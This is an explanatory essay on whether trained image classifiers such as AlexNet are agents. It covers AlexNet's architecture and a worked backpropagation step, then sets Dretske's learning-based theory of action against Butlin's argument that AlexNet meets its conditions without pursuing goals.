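# Whether trained image classifiers such as AlexNet are agents

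## How AlexNet works and what is being asked about it

AlexNet is an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto in 2012 and trained it on more than a million labelled examples. Philosophers of action have since used it as a test case for what a thing must be like to count as an agent, that is, something that acts.

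In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) compared AlexNet with a bird to argue that the American philosopher Fred Dretske's test for action is too weak. Dretske held that a system acts when learning has given an internal indicator control of its outputs. In the comparison, a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets taste good, and comes to peck at them selectively. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and learning has connected that state to pecking. It seems natural to say that the bird acts when it pecks. Similarly, AlexNet enters a certain internal state when its input is a photograph of a panda, and training has connected that state to the output "panda". Butlin wrote that AlexNet passes Dretske's test but pursues no goal and is not an agent.

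### The network

AlexNet takes in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Three numbers describe each pixel, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes eight layers of units that turn this list into probabilities for 1,000 categories. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. It passes on the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

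The first five layers are convolutional. Each uses small sets of weights, called filters, that sweep across the picture and respond to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. Three of the five layers are followed by a pooling step, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. In *Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2019) describes pooling as making the classification tolerant of differences in a feature's exact place or pose. The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The first two of these have 4,096 units each, and the last has 1,000, one for each category. The whole network has about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights.

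The three researchers who built AlexNet chose the number of layers, the sizes of the filters and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they did not write a detector for pandas or any other object. They set the weights to small random values at the start, and training adjusted them. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* in *Communications of the ACM*, they recall that most specialists at the time thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. Training gave AlexNet's first layer filters that respond to edges and stripes at particular angles, and some that respond to blobs of colour. In the last layer before the output, pictures of similar things produced similar patterns of activity. When Krizhevsky and colleagues looked up the training pictures whose patterns were closest to those of test pictures, they found dogs and elephants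 matched with other dogs and elephants in a variety of poses, although the pictures were generally far apart pixel by pixel. The paper shows five of these comparisons, with many more in its supplementary material, but does not report how often the matches are good.

The training pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that paid online workers had labelled. An annual competition used a subset of roughly 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Its usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the correct label is not among the five that a system rates most probable. Five random guesses would miss 99.5% of the time. A single AlexNet, which is the subject of the philosophical argument, missed 18.2% of the time, and the runner-up in the 2012 competition missed 26.2%. The winning entry, with an error of 15.3%, averaged the predictions of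 seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger part of ImageNet. The figure of 16.4% that is sometimes quoted is the team's score without the extra data, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

The Computer History Museum in California published AlexNet's source code in March 2025, after five years of negotiation with Google, which owned the rights. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, says the museum did so because the code is historically significant. Later networks quickly overtook AlexNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a winning top-5 error of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, against about 5% for a trained human. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. On the stricter measure that counts only a system's first choice, a single AlexNet was right about 59% of the time; Volkov, Kisel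 and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, report about 91% for the best classifier they tested. These facts have little bearing on whether AlexNet is an agent, because that question does not depend on accuracy. Butlin's argument uses AlexNet, which is simple enough for a reader to follow every step between picture and output.

### One training step

Training repeats a short procedure many times. The network receives a picture, produces its probabilities, and receives the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly. An example with three categories instead of 1,000 shows the arithmetic.

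Suppose the picture shows a panda, and the last layer gives a score of 2.0 to "bear", 1.0 to "panda" and 0.1 to "dog". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three results, which here is 11.21.

| Category | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability | Target | Error signal |
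|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |
| panda | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | −0.76 |
| dog | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The network assigned its highest probability to the wrong animal. The loss measures how poorly it did as a single number. For AlexNet, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Here the loss is −ln(0.242), or about 1.42. If the network had assigned "panda" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero.

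The next step is to work out how the loss would change if each score changed a little. The loss is the logarithm of the total (11.21) minus the score for "panda". Its rate of change with respect to any score is the probability of that category, less 1 if the category is the correct one. These rates make up the error signal, which is (0.66, −0.76, 0.10) for "bear", "panda" and "dog". A positive entry means that raising the score would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that it would lower the loss. The loss would therefore fall if the score for "bear" were lower, the score for "panda" higher and the score for "dog" very slightly lower.

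Training cannot adjust the scores directly, because they result from the weights. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed. Suppose one unit in the layer just before the output had an activity of 0.5 for this picture. The rate of change for the weight that connects it to "panda" is the error signal times the activity, −0.76 × 0.5 = −0.38. The algorithm moves the weight the opposite way by a small fraction of that amount. With a fraction of 0.01, the starting value Krizhevsky and colleagues used, the weight to "panda" rises by 0.0038, while the same unit's weight to "bear" falls by 0.0033. If a unit's activity was zero for this picture, its weights to the output do not change. Over many pictures, the connections to "panda" that grow are therefore mostly those from units that tend to be active when the picture shows a panda.

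Backpropagation then goes one layer further down. The unit in the example affects the loss through all three of its outgoing weights. If these are 0.4 to "bear", 0.1 to "panda" and 0.2 to "dog", its error signal is 0.66 × 0.4 − 0.76 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.2, or about 0.21. This is positive, so the unit was too active for a picture with this label, and the algorithm changes the weights that feed it so that it responds a little less to such a picture. The algorithm calculates an error signal for each active unit in the layer below in the same way, and so on down to the filters applied to the pixels.

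Krizhevsky and colleagues did this for 128 pictures at a time and averaged the results before each adjustment. Their rule also carried over part of the previous adjustment and shrank every weight slightly towards zero. They went through the training set about 90 times in five to six days, making about 840,000 adjustments. To stop the network from just memorising its examples, they trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and at each step they switched off a random half of the units in two of the fully connected layers so that no unit could rely on particular others.

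### Supervised and reinforcement learning

AlexNet is trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback on each output is the correct output for that input. Butlin takes his definition from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The learner is given example pairs, each with an input and the output that some unknown function assigns to it, and must find a function that approximates the unknown one. For AlexNet, the inputs are pictures and the outputs are labels. Butlin points out that the feedback specifies exactly what the learner should have produced, and that the examples are independent of one another, so AlexNet's output for one picture has no influence on which picture comes next. An output counts as correct if it matches the label in the data, but the label itself can be wrong. Volkov and colleagues went through the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to check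 ImageNet classifiers and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, though they make no claim about the pictures used for training.

In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a numerical reward, which can be positive, negative or zero. It measures how well the learner did but doesn't show what the learner should have done. Usually the learner's output also helps determine its next input. For example, a program learning to play a video game receives the image on the screen and produces a move, then receives any change in score and a new image that depends partly on that move. Such a learner aims, in the technical sense, for the highest total reward over an episode, which is a whole run of inputs and outputs, such as one game. This makes the problem harder, because a move that earns no points now may be the only way to reach a part of the game where many points are available. Algorithms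 such as Q-learning are designed to credit such moves for the later rewards they make possible.

Machine learning researchers routinely call reinforcement learners "agents" but do not use the word for image classifiers or spam filters. This usage alone proves nothing, but Butlin thinks it marks a real difference. That difference also complicates the comparison between the bird and the network, because a good taste is much more like a reward than a label, and no one shows the bird the correct response to a pellet.

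### Representation, action and goals

The question of whether AlexNet is an agent combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether its internal states represent anything. A state that merely correlates with some condition carries information about it, as smoke does about fire, but a representation stands for something and can be inaccurate. The second is whether AlexNet acts or merely produces outputs, as a kettle produces steam. The third is whether it has goals, that is, whether it does what it does in order to bring about some result.

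Philosophers relate representation, goals and agency in different ways. For Dretske, the learning that makes an internal state a representation also makes the resulting behaviour an action, so AlexNet cannot act unless its states represent. Butlin leaves representation aside and links action to goals. In his sense of "goal", all agents have goals and nothing else does. He means neither having an aim in mind nor the goal-directed behaviour that psychologists contrast with habit. One could consistently agree with Dretske's theory that the "panda" pattern represents something and with Butlin that AlexNet pursues no goals. Someone who denies that the pattern represents anything can use Dretske's theory to reject AlexNet's agency without considering goals.

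The question is whether AlexNet has minimal agency, the least demanding kind, which is Butlin's subject. Minimal agency marks the most basic distinction between agents and everything else, so a minimal agent may be very simple, as many animals are. Nobody in this debate supposes that AlexNet makes plans, works with others, has emotions or reflects on its motives, as people do.

In Butlin's first example, a glacier interacts with its surroundings by grinding rock and carving out valleys, but it isn't supposed to do anything, so it can't do badly. Butlin concludes that an agent's activity must at least be open to some standard of success that is not arbitrary. His second example, the heart, meets this requirement. Natural selection kept hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and a heart that pumps weakly is failing at it. Yet a heart is not an agent, so minimal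 agency must require something besides a function.

AlexNet is clearly unlike the glacier, because it can make errors. If it outputs "bear" for a picture of a panda, it is wrong by the standard its training was meant to enforce. It is harder to say whether AlexNet differs from the heart. Butlin classes the two together, as things that perform a function but have no goal. AlexNet's function is to classify images. Dretske's theory supports separating them, because it draws the line at learning. Evolution gave the heart its function, whereas learning produced the link between AlexNet's "panda" pattern and its "panda" output, as it did the link between the bird's visual state and its pecking.

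## Dretske's theory: how learning gives a state content and makes behaviour action

Dretske used learning to distinguish action from other behaviour because of a problem about how thoughts cause movement. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he describes going to the kitchen because he was thirsty and thought there was still a beer in the fridge. But his legs moved because electrical impulses from his central nervous system made his muscles contract. If biologists can explain every movement this way, the belief about the beer seems unnecessary to the explanation. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe Dretske's aim as showing how both explanations can be true.

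The difficulty remains even if there are no souls and a belief is just a state of the brain. A brain state can make a leg move, but it might do so through its electrical properties alone, in which case it would make no difference that the belief is about beer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), most philosophers now understand the problem of mental causation as a question about whether mental properties make a difference to what the body does. Dretske agreed with Donald Davidson that reasons explain behaviour by causing it, as Jaegwon Kim notes in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010). Dretske therefore had to show that the content of a belief, meaning what is believed, can make a causal difference.

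In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), Dretske applied the same requirement to agency. He wrote that "the thinking must explain the doing" (quoted in Bauer, *Normativity without Artifice*, 2007), so it is not enough for an agent to have thoughts and also to do things.

### From indication to misrepresentation

The theory starts from indication, a relation that exists throughout nature. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. If the tree stood in a dry region, the ring may also indicate that the year was wet. Lockery and Stich use this example to show that indication is not mysterious and that one state can indicate many things at once.

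Dretske says that a state indicates a condition only if the probability of the condition, given the state, is 1 under the laws of nature and certain background conditions. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, illustrates the consequence with someone who sometimes mistakes a horse for a cow. Suppose a certain brain state occurs 95 times in front of a cow and 5 times in front of a horse. The probability of a cow given the state is 0.95, so the state indicates only that a cow or a horse is present. If a large dog can also produce the state, it indicates only that a cow, a horse or a large dog is present. Indication can therefore never be false. Since beliefs can be false, something more is needed to turn an indicator into a representation.

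In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state can misrepresent only if it has a function. His example is a faulty doorbell that rings when no one has pressed the button. The ring does not indicate a visitor, because there is none, but people still take it to mean that someone is at the door, because a doorbell's function is to indicate that. The ring counts as a false alarm only because the doorbell has this function.

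A doorbell gets its function from the people who install it, so it can't show how a mind could have content of its own. As Feser (2010) explains, Dretske looked for functions that come from biological needs. One of his examples was marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer the bacteria towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into the oxygen. This is an error by the magnetic sensor if its function is to indicate safe water, but philosophers disagree about whether its function is that or only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

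In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske gave learning the main role. His model is operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the results of what it does. In Lockery and Stich's example, a rat in a box gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, some state in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on but does not cause pressing. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, the state that indicates the light comes to cause pressing. States that indicate other features of the box do not, because the food did not depend on those features.

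Dretske calls this process recruitment. Learning makes the state a cause of pressing because of what the state indicates, and this gives the state the function of indicating it. For Dretske, an indicator with that function is a representation, and one that guides behaviour in this way is a belief, or at least a very simple forerunner of one. He borrowed from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are maps "by means of which we steer". Because the state now has this function, it can be wrong. If a reflection from the window puts the trained rat into the same state while the light is off, the state fails at its function and represents the light as on.

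Learning also gives the state a narrower content than everything that can trigger it. In Rupert's example, seeing a cow, or sometimes a horse, triggers a brain state that comes to make a person fetch a milking stool. Fetching the stool succeeds only when the animal is a cow, so only encounters with cows strengthen the link between the state and the behaviour. The state therefore comes to represent a cow, even though horses can still trigger it.

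On the strict definition, the state never indicated a cow, so indicating a cow can't be the reason learning recruited it. One solution is to appeal to background conditions. The learning may have taken place in a barn with no horses, where the state does guarantee a cow. Another solution is to relax the definition. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation, and Butlin also requires only correlation when he states Dretske's theory. If a state is right 95% of the time, a response to it can still be rewarded often enough for an animal to learn it. Butlin's argument about AlexNet needs this looser definition, because a classifier that makes errors is unlikely to have internal states that guarantee anything about its pictures.

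### Triggering and structuring causes

Recruitment is supposed to explain how content can make a difference to behaviour. The explanation depends on Dretske's definition of behaviour as a process in which an internal state causes a movement. The movement is only the last part of that process. This definition distinguishes a rat pressing a lever, where the main cause of the movement is inside the rat, from an experimenter lifting the rat's paw, where the paw moves but the rat does nothing.

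Someone who asks why a process of this kind took place may be asking for its triggering cause, which set it off on this occasion, or its structuring cause, which explains why the internal state leads to this movement and not some other. Dretske uses a computer to illustrate the difference in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

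Lockery and Stich give a stranger case. On a warm afternoon, a friend's garage door opens because the rising temperature has bent a metal strip in a thermostat on the wall, closing a circuit and starting the motor. This fully explains what triggered the door, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to it. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps it was a joke. A description of the strip and the motor, however detailed, would not show which reason is correct.

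Dretske thought that content could not explain behaviour just by being a property of the state that triggers it. His example, as Rupert retells it, is an opera singer whose high note shatters a glass. The glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sound, and would have broken in the same way if the words she sang had meant something else. The content of a brain state seems equally irrelevant to the movement the state triggers. Gerard O'Brien's essay *How Does Mind Matter?* sets out the conflict. What a state represents depends on its relations to things outside the head, such as cows or beer, but the properties of the brain itself wholly determine how the muscles move, so those relations have nothing further to contribute.

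Content can still be relevant to the structuring cause. Before training, the rat's light-indicating state could have become linked to pressing, to grooming or to nothing. It became linked to pressing because pressing brought food when the light was on, and this state occurred when the light was on. The state's relation to the light therefore helps explain why the rat is now wired as it is. Dretske concluded that reasons explain behaviour by explaining why an internal state causes the movement it does, while biology explains how the process runs once it has started.

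### The three conditions and three test cases

Butlin condenses the theory into three conditions. Let R be a type of internal state, E a feature of the environment, and B a type of output. An output of type B is an action only if:

1. R-states in the system correlate with E.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. This learning happens in part because R-states correlate with E.

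A particular output is an action when an R-state causes it by the route that learning set up, and a system that performs actions is an agent. An output can therefore look exactly like an action without being one. If a loud noise startled the rat into hitting the lever, the movement would not be an action, because the state that indicates the light would not have caused it.

The bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. E is the presence of a red pellet, R is the visual state that such pellets produce, and B is pecking. The first condition holds before any learning, because the bird's eyes and brain already respond distinctively to red pellets. The second holds because the bird learns to peck selectively when in that state. The third holds because the pellets that tasted good when the bird pecked them were red. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state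 would have brought no more food than pecking at other times, and the bird would have had no reason to connect the state with pecking.

The third condition can fail even when the second holds. Suppose a feeder drops grain at random moments, and a lamp happens to be on for the first few drops. A pigeon that was pecking at the time might learn to peck whenever the lamp is on. Its visual state correlates with the lamp being on, and it has learned to peck in that state, but the correlation did not help produce the learning. The pigeon could have learned in the same way to peck in any other state active when the grain fell. On Dretske's theory, the pigeon's brain has not recruited the state for what it indicates.

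The bend of a thermostat's metal strip is an internal state that correlates with the temperature and turns on the heating. The thermostat meets the first condition but fails the second, because the connection was made by an engineer, not learned. The engineer connected the strip to the heating because the strip indicates temperature. As Lockery and Stich point out, this is a structuring explanation that appeals to indication, like the explanation of the rat. But it relies on the engineer's beliefs and purposes, and Dretske wanted to explain beliefs and purposes without assuming any. Similar reasoning once led him to deny that anything artificial could be intelligent.

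The scarlet gilia is a wild plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators. Butlin reasons that the plant must have an internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change. The plant too meets the first condition but fails the second, because the connection was inherited rather than learned.

| | R-states correlate with E | The system learns to produce B in R-states | The correlation helps to explain the learning |
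|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Yes: visual state and red pellets | Yes: it comes to peck selectively | Yes: pecking at red pellets tasted good |
| Thermostat | Yes: bend of the strip and temperature | No: an engineer made the connection | No: there was no learning |
| Scarlet gilia | Yes: internal state and season | No: the plant inherited the connection | No: there was no learning |

The plant is the harder case for Dretske, because no designer's beliefs are involved. In the passage that Bauer quotes, he argues that the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted pollinators. The trained bird will likewise peck at the next red thing it sees, even if that turns out to be a plastic bead, but it would not be pecking now if its earlier pecks had brought it nothing. Nothing that happened to this particular plant as a result of changing colour explains why it changes colour. Success mattered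 only in the plant's lineage, where ancestors that attracted more pollinators presumably left more offspring. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count here when evolution and design do not.

Bauer also notes that Dretske refuses to ascribe purposes to plants but accepts natural functions when discussing representation. The two positions are compatible if something can have a function without having a purpose, as the heart does. The colour change may have the function of attracting pollinators without the plant doing anything in order to attract them.

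How well the three conditions fit real animals depends partly on how their brains work. Lockery and Stich found good evidence for two of the things Dretske's theory requires. Recordings from the visual and touch systems had shown states that vary with particular stimuli, and artificially stimulating the right places in the brain or spinal cord had produced particular movements. In 1989 little was known about how operant conditioning connects such states to movements, so they turned to classical conditioning, which was better understood. In Pavlov's experiments, meat powder followed the sound of a bell whatever the dog did, and the dog came to salivate at the bell. They concluded that the theory agrees well with the known physiology and that, on Dretske's analysis, both kinds of conditioning involve mental representation. But they thought the theory describes human beliefs poorly, and so captures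 a kind of representation useful for studying animals rather than what people ordinarily mean by thought.

Classical conditioning raises a difficulty for the three conditions as a test of action. Pavlov's dog has an internal state that correlates with the bell, and it learns to salivate in that state partly because of the correlation. Its salivating therefore seems to meet all three conditions, though few people would call it an action. Rupert's version of the theory avoids this result by also requiring that the state gain control of a movement because the movement succeeded and its success strengthened the link between state and movement. The dog's salivating doesn't meet this requirement, because the dog got its meat whether or not it salivated. Whether the theory counts too many movements as actions therefore depends on what kind of feedback counts as learning, which the three conditions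 don't specify.

### Whether past indication explains present behaviour

Suppose the trained bird sees a red pellet this afternoon and pecks at it. Its visual state causes the peck by sending signals to its muscles. The pellets it ate last month explain how this wiring arose, but now that the wiring exists, the bird would peck in the same way even if it had arisen by accident. Many critics concluded that Dretske had answered the wrong question. As Carrie Figdor summarises their complaint in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), Dretske explained why a type of mental state causes one type of movement and not another, but the critics wanted to know how content plays a part each time a particular state causes a particular movement.

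The best reply uses Dretske's definition of behaviour, on which pecking is the whole process of the visual state causing the bird's beak to move. Neuroscience explains why the beak moved, but explaining the pecking means explaining why that state has that effect in this bird, and the reason is what the bird learned. Each peck is an instance of this process, so the learning is relevant to each peck even though it is over. Similarly, if the garage door opens this afternoon, the wiring that the friend did years ago is still a large part of the explanation, and it is the part that a puzzled visitor wants to hear.

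In some cases the learning also continues. Rupert notes that, on Dretske's account, reinforcement can maintain a state's control of a movement as well as establish it. If red pellets turned bitter, the bird would probably stop pecking at them after a while. So the connection persists partly because the bird's visual state still correlates with good food. This second reply is not available for a system that has stopped learning, such as a network whose weights no longer change.

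Hofmann and Schulte (2014) raise a problem that these replies do not address. They argue in *The structuring causes of behavior* that the real structuring causes of behaviour differ markedly from the facts about meaning to which Dretske gave that role. For Dretske, a fact about meaning is a fact about what a state has the function of indicating. But the rat's state acquires its function only through recruitment, so the function can't have caused the recruitment. Lynne Rudder Baker made the related charge that the theory is circular, which Richardson (1996) tries to answer in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*.

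Dretske can avoid circularity by placing the events in order. The state first indicates the light, this helps to link the state to pressing, and the state then acquires the function of indicating the light. But the cause in this sequence is the earlier indication, and the content appears only at the end. One can say, as Rupert does, that acquiring the content is the process of becoming linked to the behaviour for this reason. Content is then part of the explanation, but in a weaker sense than most people mean when they say that someone went to the kitchen because of what he believed.

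Others have tried to give content a more direct role. Figdor argues that Dretske, who does not reduce behaviour to bodily movement, should treat mental states the same way, and that their content could then matter on each occasion. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, rejects the assumption that a mental state's causal powers depend only on its local physical make-up, and thinks Dretske conceded too much to the worry about content's causal role. Both proposals rely on claims about causation that are at least as contentious as Dretske's theory.

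A system can meet the three conditions even if Hofmann and Schulte are right, because the conditions require only that a correlation helped bring about some learning. But Dretske called the resulting behaviour action because he held that thought governs it. If content does not explain behaviour, a system could meet the conditions and still lack the feature that was supposed to make it an agent.

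## The case that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions

Butlin grants Dretske's claim that agency requires learning, and he does not take up the dispute over whether content explains behaviour. He objects that Dretske's three conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet meets them. To apply them to AlexNet, let E be the presence of a panda in the picture, R the pattern of activity that pictures of pandas produce in the layers near the output, and B an output that gives "panda" a high probability and every other category a low one.

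### How AlexNet meets each condition

R-states must correlate with E. Butlin assumes, without citing a measurement, that a trained AlexNet has some pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet's accuracy makes this assumption fairly safe, because the last layer calculates its scores only from the activities in the layer below. If those activities did not vary with what the picture shows, the scores would not either, and AlexNet could do no better than guess. The pattern might track pandas or only something that usually comes with them, such as black and white patches, and finding out which takes experiments on units inside networks.

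AlexNet must also learn to produce B in R-states. Its weights were random at the start, so any link between pictures of pandas and the output "panda" would have been an accident. Butlin calls the changes that followed learning because they were systematic, came from within the system, responded to feedback and improved performance, and because AlexNet's designers built it to change in this way.

Finally, AlexNet must learn this partly because R-states correlate with E. Butlin argues that it does, because training tends to preserve the combinations of weights through which the "panda" pattern causes the "panda" output. A simple example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose pandas, bears and dogs are the only categories and are equally common, and early in training the network gives each a probability of 1/3 for every picture. The error signal for "panda" is then 1/3 − 1, or −2/3, when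 the picture shows a panda, and 1/3 when it shows a bear or a dog. Suppose also that the layer before the output contains a selective unit, with an activity of 0.6 for pandas and zero for everything else, and a constant unit, with an activity of 0.6 for every picture. Training pushes the weight from each unit to "panda" by the negative of the error signal times the unit's activity.

| Push on the weight to "panda" | Panda picture | Bear picture | Dog picture | Total |
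|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Constant unit | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both units respond identically to pictures of pandas, but the selective unit's weight to "panda" grows, while the changes to the constant unit's weight cancel out. The selective unit gains influence over the output because its activity correlates with pandas, as the third condition requires. AlexNet was also trained on so many pictures of each category that a coincidence in a few of them would have had much less effect than the lamp that happened to be on when the pigeon's grain fell.

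The bird's visual system responds distinctively to red pellets before the bird learns anything about eating them, but AlexNet has no good panda detector before training. Backpropagation builds the detector and connects it to the output at the same time. If learning produces the correlation between the detector and pandas, that correlation may seem unable to explain the learning.

At each step of training, a correlation that already exists helps to explain the next change in the weights. Even random weights make some units slightly more active for pandas than for other animals. Training strengthens those units' connections to "panda", then adjusts the weights below them so that they respond more strongly to pandas. The improved correlation leads training to strengthen the connections further. The third condition requires only that the learning happen "in part" because of the correlation, so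 the network doesn't need a finished detector at the start.

### The parity argument

The case for AlexNet is strongest against anyone who uses Dretske's conditions to show that the bird acts. For each fact about the bird that satisfies a condition, there is a matching fact about AlexNet. Unlike AlexNet, the bird is alive, has a body, gets hungry, and changes what it sees next by moving around. But none of the three conditions requires any of these, so these differences can't justify a different verdict under the theory as it stands.

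Lockery and Stich argued, before AlexNet existed, that Dretske's theory does not require learning to create a new connection. It requires only that the state's role as an indicator explain why its connection won out over others. Someone might otherwise object that the bird forms a new connection, while training only adjusts connections that AlexNet already had. An electrician who wires a thermostat to a garage door does create a new connection, but the studies Lockery and Stich review suggest that conditioning in animals strengthens weak connections already in place. AlexNet's training is like the animal case, since its units had small random weights between them before training began.

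Someone who accepts the parity argument can conclude either that AlexNet is a minimal agent or that Dretske's theory is too weak. The choice depends on whether they are more confident in the theory or in the judgment that AlexNet is not an agent. Butlin concludes that the theory is too weak, because he thinks that AlexNet pursues no goal and that people would not naturally describe it as an agent.

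There is some case for calling AlexNet an agent, since minimal agency is supposed to be undemanding and people may resist ascribing it to a classifier because they are thinking of human agency. But dismissing their intuition creates a problem for a follower of Dretske. When Dennett asked why agency should require learning, one simple answer was that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it relies on the same kind of intuition as his own objection. If we can overrule intuition about AlexNet, a defender of the learning condition needs a better reason for excluding the thermostat.

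Butlin names no philosopher who accepts that AlexNet is an agent on these grounds. The closest claim is in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which says that Dretske's account of belief would apparently let artificial systems have states that are about things, if they acquired the right history through learning. That claim is about belief rather than action, and it does not use AlexNet as its example. Arguments that Dretske's criteria are too generous are easier to find. Aguilera, in a doctoral thesis on when to ascribe minds to non-human agents, uses a *reductio ad absurdum* against the criteria of Dretske and four other philosophers.

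A defender could also say that the three conditions are necessary for action but not sufficient. This would avoid the result that AlexNet acts, but the theory would still lack an account of what else action requires. Butlin agrees that a further condition is needed and proposes sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs.

### Replies that would exclude AlexNet

Dretske defined behaviour as an internal state's causing a movement. AlexNet only outputs a list of 1,000 probabilities, so one could object that it has no behaviour and can't act. But suppose a zoo connected AlexNet to a camera and a motor that opens a gate whenever "panda" gets the highest probability. An internal state would then cause a movement through connections that AlexNet learned. An engineer would have made the last connection, from the output to the motor, but a bird doesn't learn the connections from its nerves to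 its muscles either. If the objection is right, AlexNet would become an agent as soon as someone attached the motor, which is hard to believe because the motor adds nothing to what AlexNet has learned. The objection also makes it unclear how a person could act by doing a sum in her head.

A more serious reply is that the second condition requires the system itself to learn, but the training program does the learning and AlexNet is merely what it works on. Butlin's definitions give this some support. He uses "system" for a particular running implementation of an algorithm, and says that another program generated AlexNet's algorithm by supervised learning.

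However, training makes the network better at recognising pandas, not the training program. Animals also have mechanisms that change connections without themselves learning the response. In Lockery and Stich's account of the sea slug *Aplysia*, one nerve cell responds to a shock to the tail by strengthening a connection between two other cells, so that the slug pulls in its gill more strongly. It would be odd to say that this cell had learned to pull in the gill. In *An Unconventional Look at AI*, Salay denies that today's machine learning systems are intelligent but still calls them "indirect" learners.

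The reply does show that Butlin needs to be careful about where the system ends. He says that AlexNet's changes come from within, which is true only if the system includes the training program. In the slug, the cell that strengthens the connection is part of the same animal, whereas AlexNet's engineers can delete the training program after training. One could count the network and the program together as the learner, but then the network that remains is only part of what learned. Dretske's conditions don't specify where to draw this boundary, so excluding AlexNet on this ground would require a further principle.

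Another argument for excluding AlexNet is that people supplied its standard of success, but people also set the standard in Dretske's main example of learning. An experimenter decided that pressing the lever would bring food only when the light was on. The rat's internal state could still acquire a function of its own, because the food really did depend on the light. Similarly, online workers decided which pictures to label "panda", but the corrections that AlexNet received really did depend on what was in the pictures, apart from some errors in the labels. The pattern inside AlexNet therefore need not mean "panda" only in the way that a doorbell's ring means that someone is at the door.

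The two cases still differ in an important way, because food matters to the rat whatever the experimenter wants, while a correct label does nothing for AlexNet. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, held that computers do not deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols must be relevant to whatever manipulates them. On this view, AlexNet's "panda" pattern might fail to represent anything because pandas do not matter to AlexNet. This is a much better reason for excluding AlexNet, but relevance is not one of the three conditions. Adding it would change the theory, which would then have to explain what makes something relevant to a system. Butlin notes that every real capacity to learn comes from either natural selection or design. Evolution made certain tastes rewarding to the bird, and engineers made low loss the aim of AlexNet's training. A defender of Dretske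 would have to show why only natural selection can make success matter to the learner.

### Dretske on artificial intelligence

Dretske sometimes excluded machines for a more general reason, that they owe what they can do to their makers. John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, held that adding machines do not really add, and Dretske agreed in *Machines and the Mental* (1985). People add by using them. A calculator's symbols stand for numbers only because people interpret them that way, so what the symbols mean has no bearing on what the calculator does. Dretske thought it was worth denying machines even an ability as small as adding, because if they had it, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached".

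According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske holds that natural selection and learning are crucial to producing states with genuine content. A machine built to behave just like a thinking person would be like counterfeit money, which can be indistinguishable from real money but has the wrong origin. This view rules out genuine content in a calculator, whose engineers decided in advance what each of its states would do, but not obviously in a machine that learns.

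According to Butlin, Dretske argued in *Can Intelligence Be Artificial?* (1993) that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence requires learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had mentioned learning in connectionist systems five years earlier, in *Explaining Behavior*. Connectionist systems, which include AlexNet, are networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. If such networks can learn, then some artificial things are at least partly products of learning.

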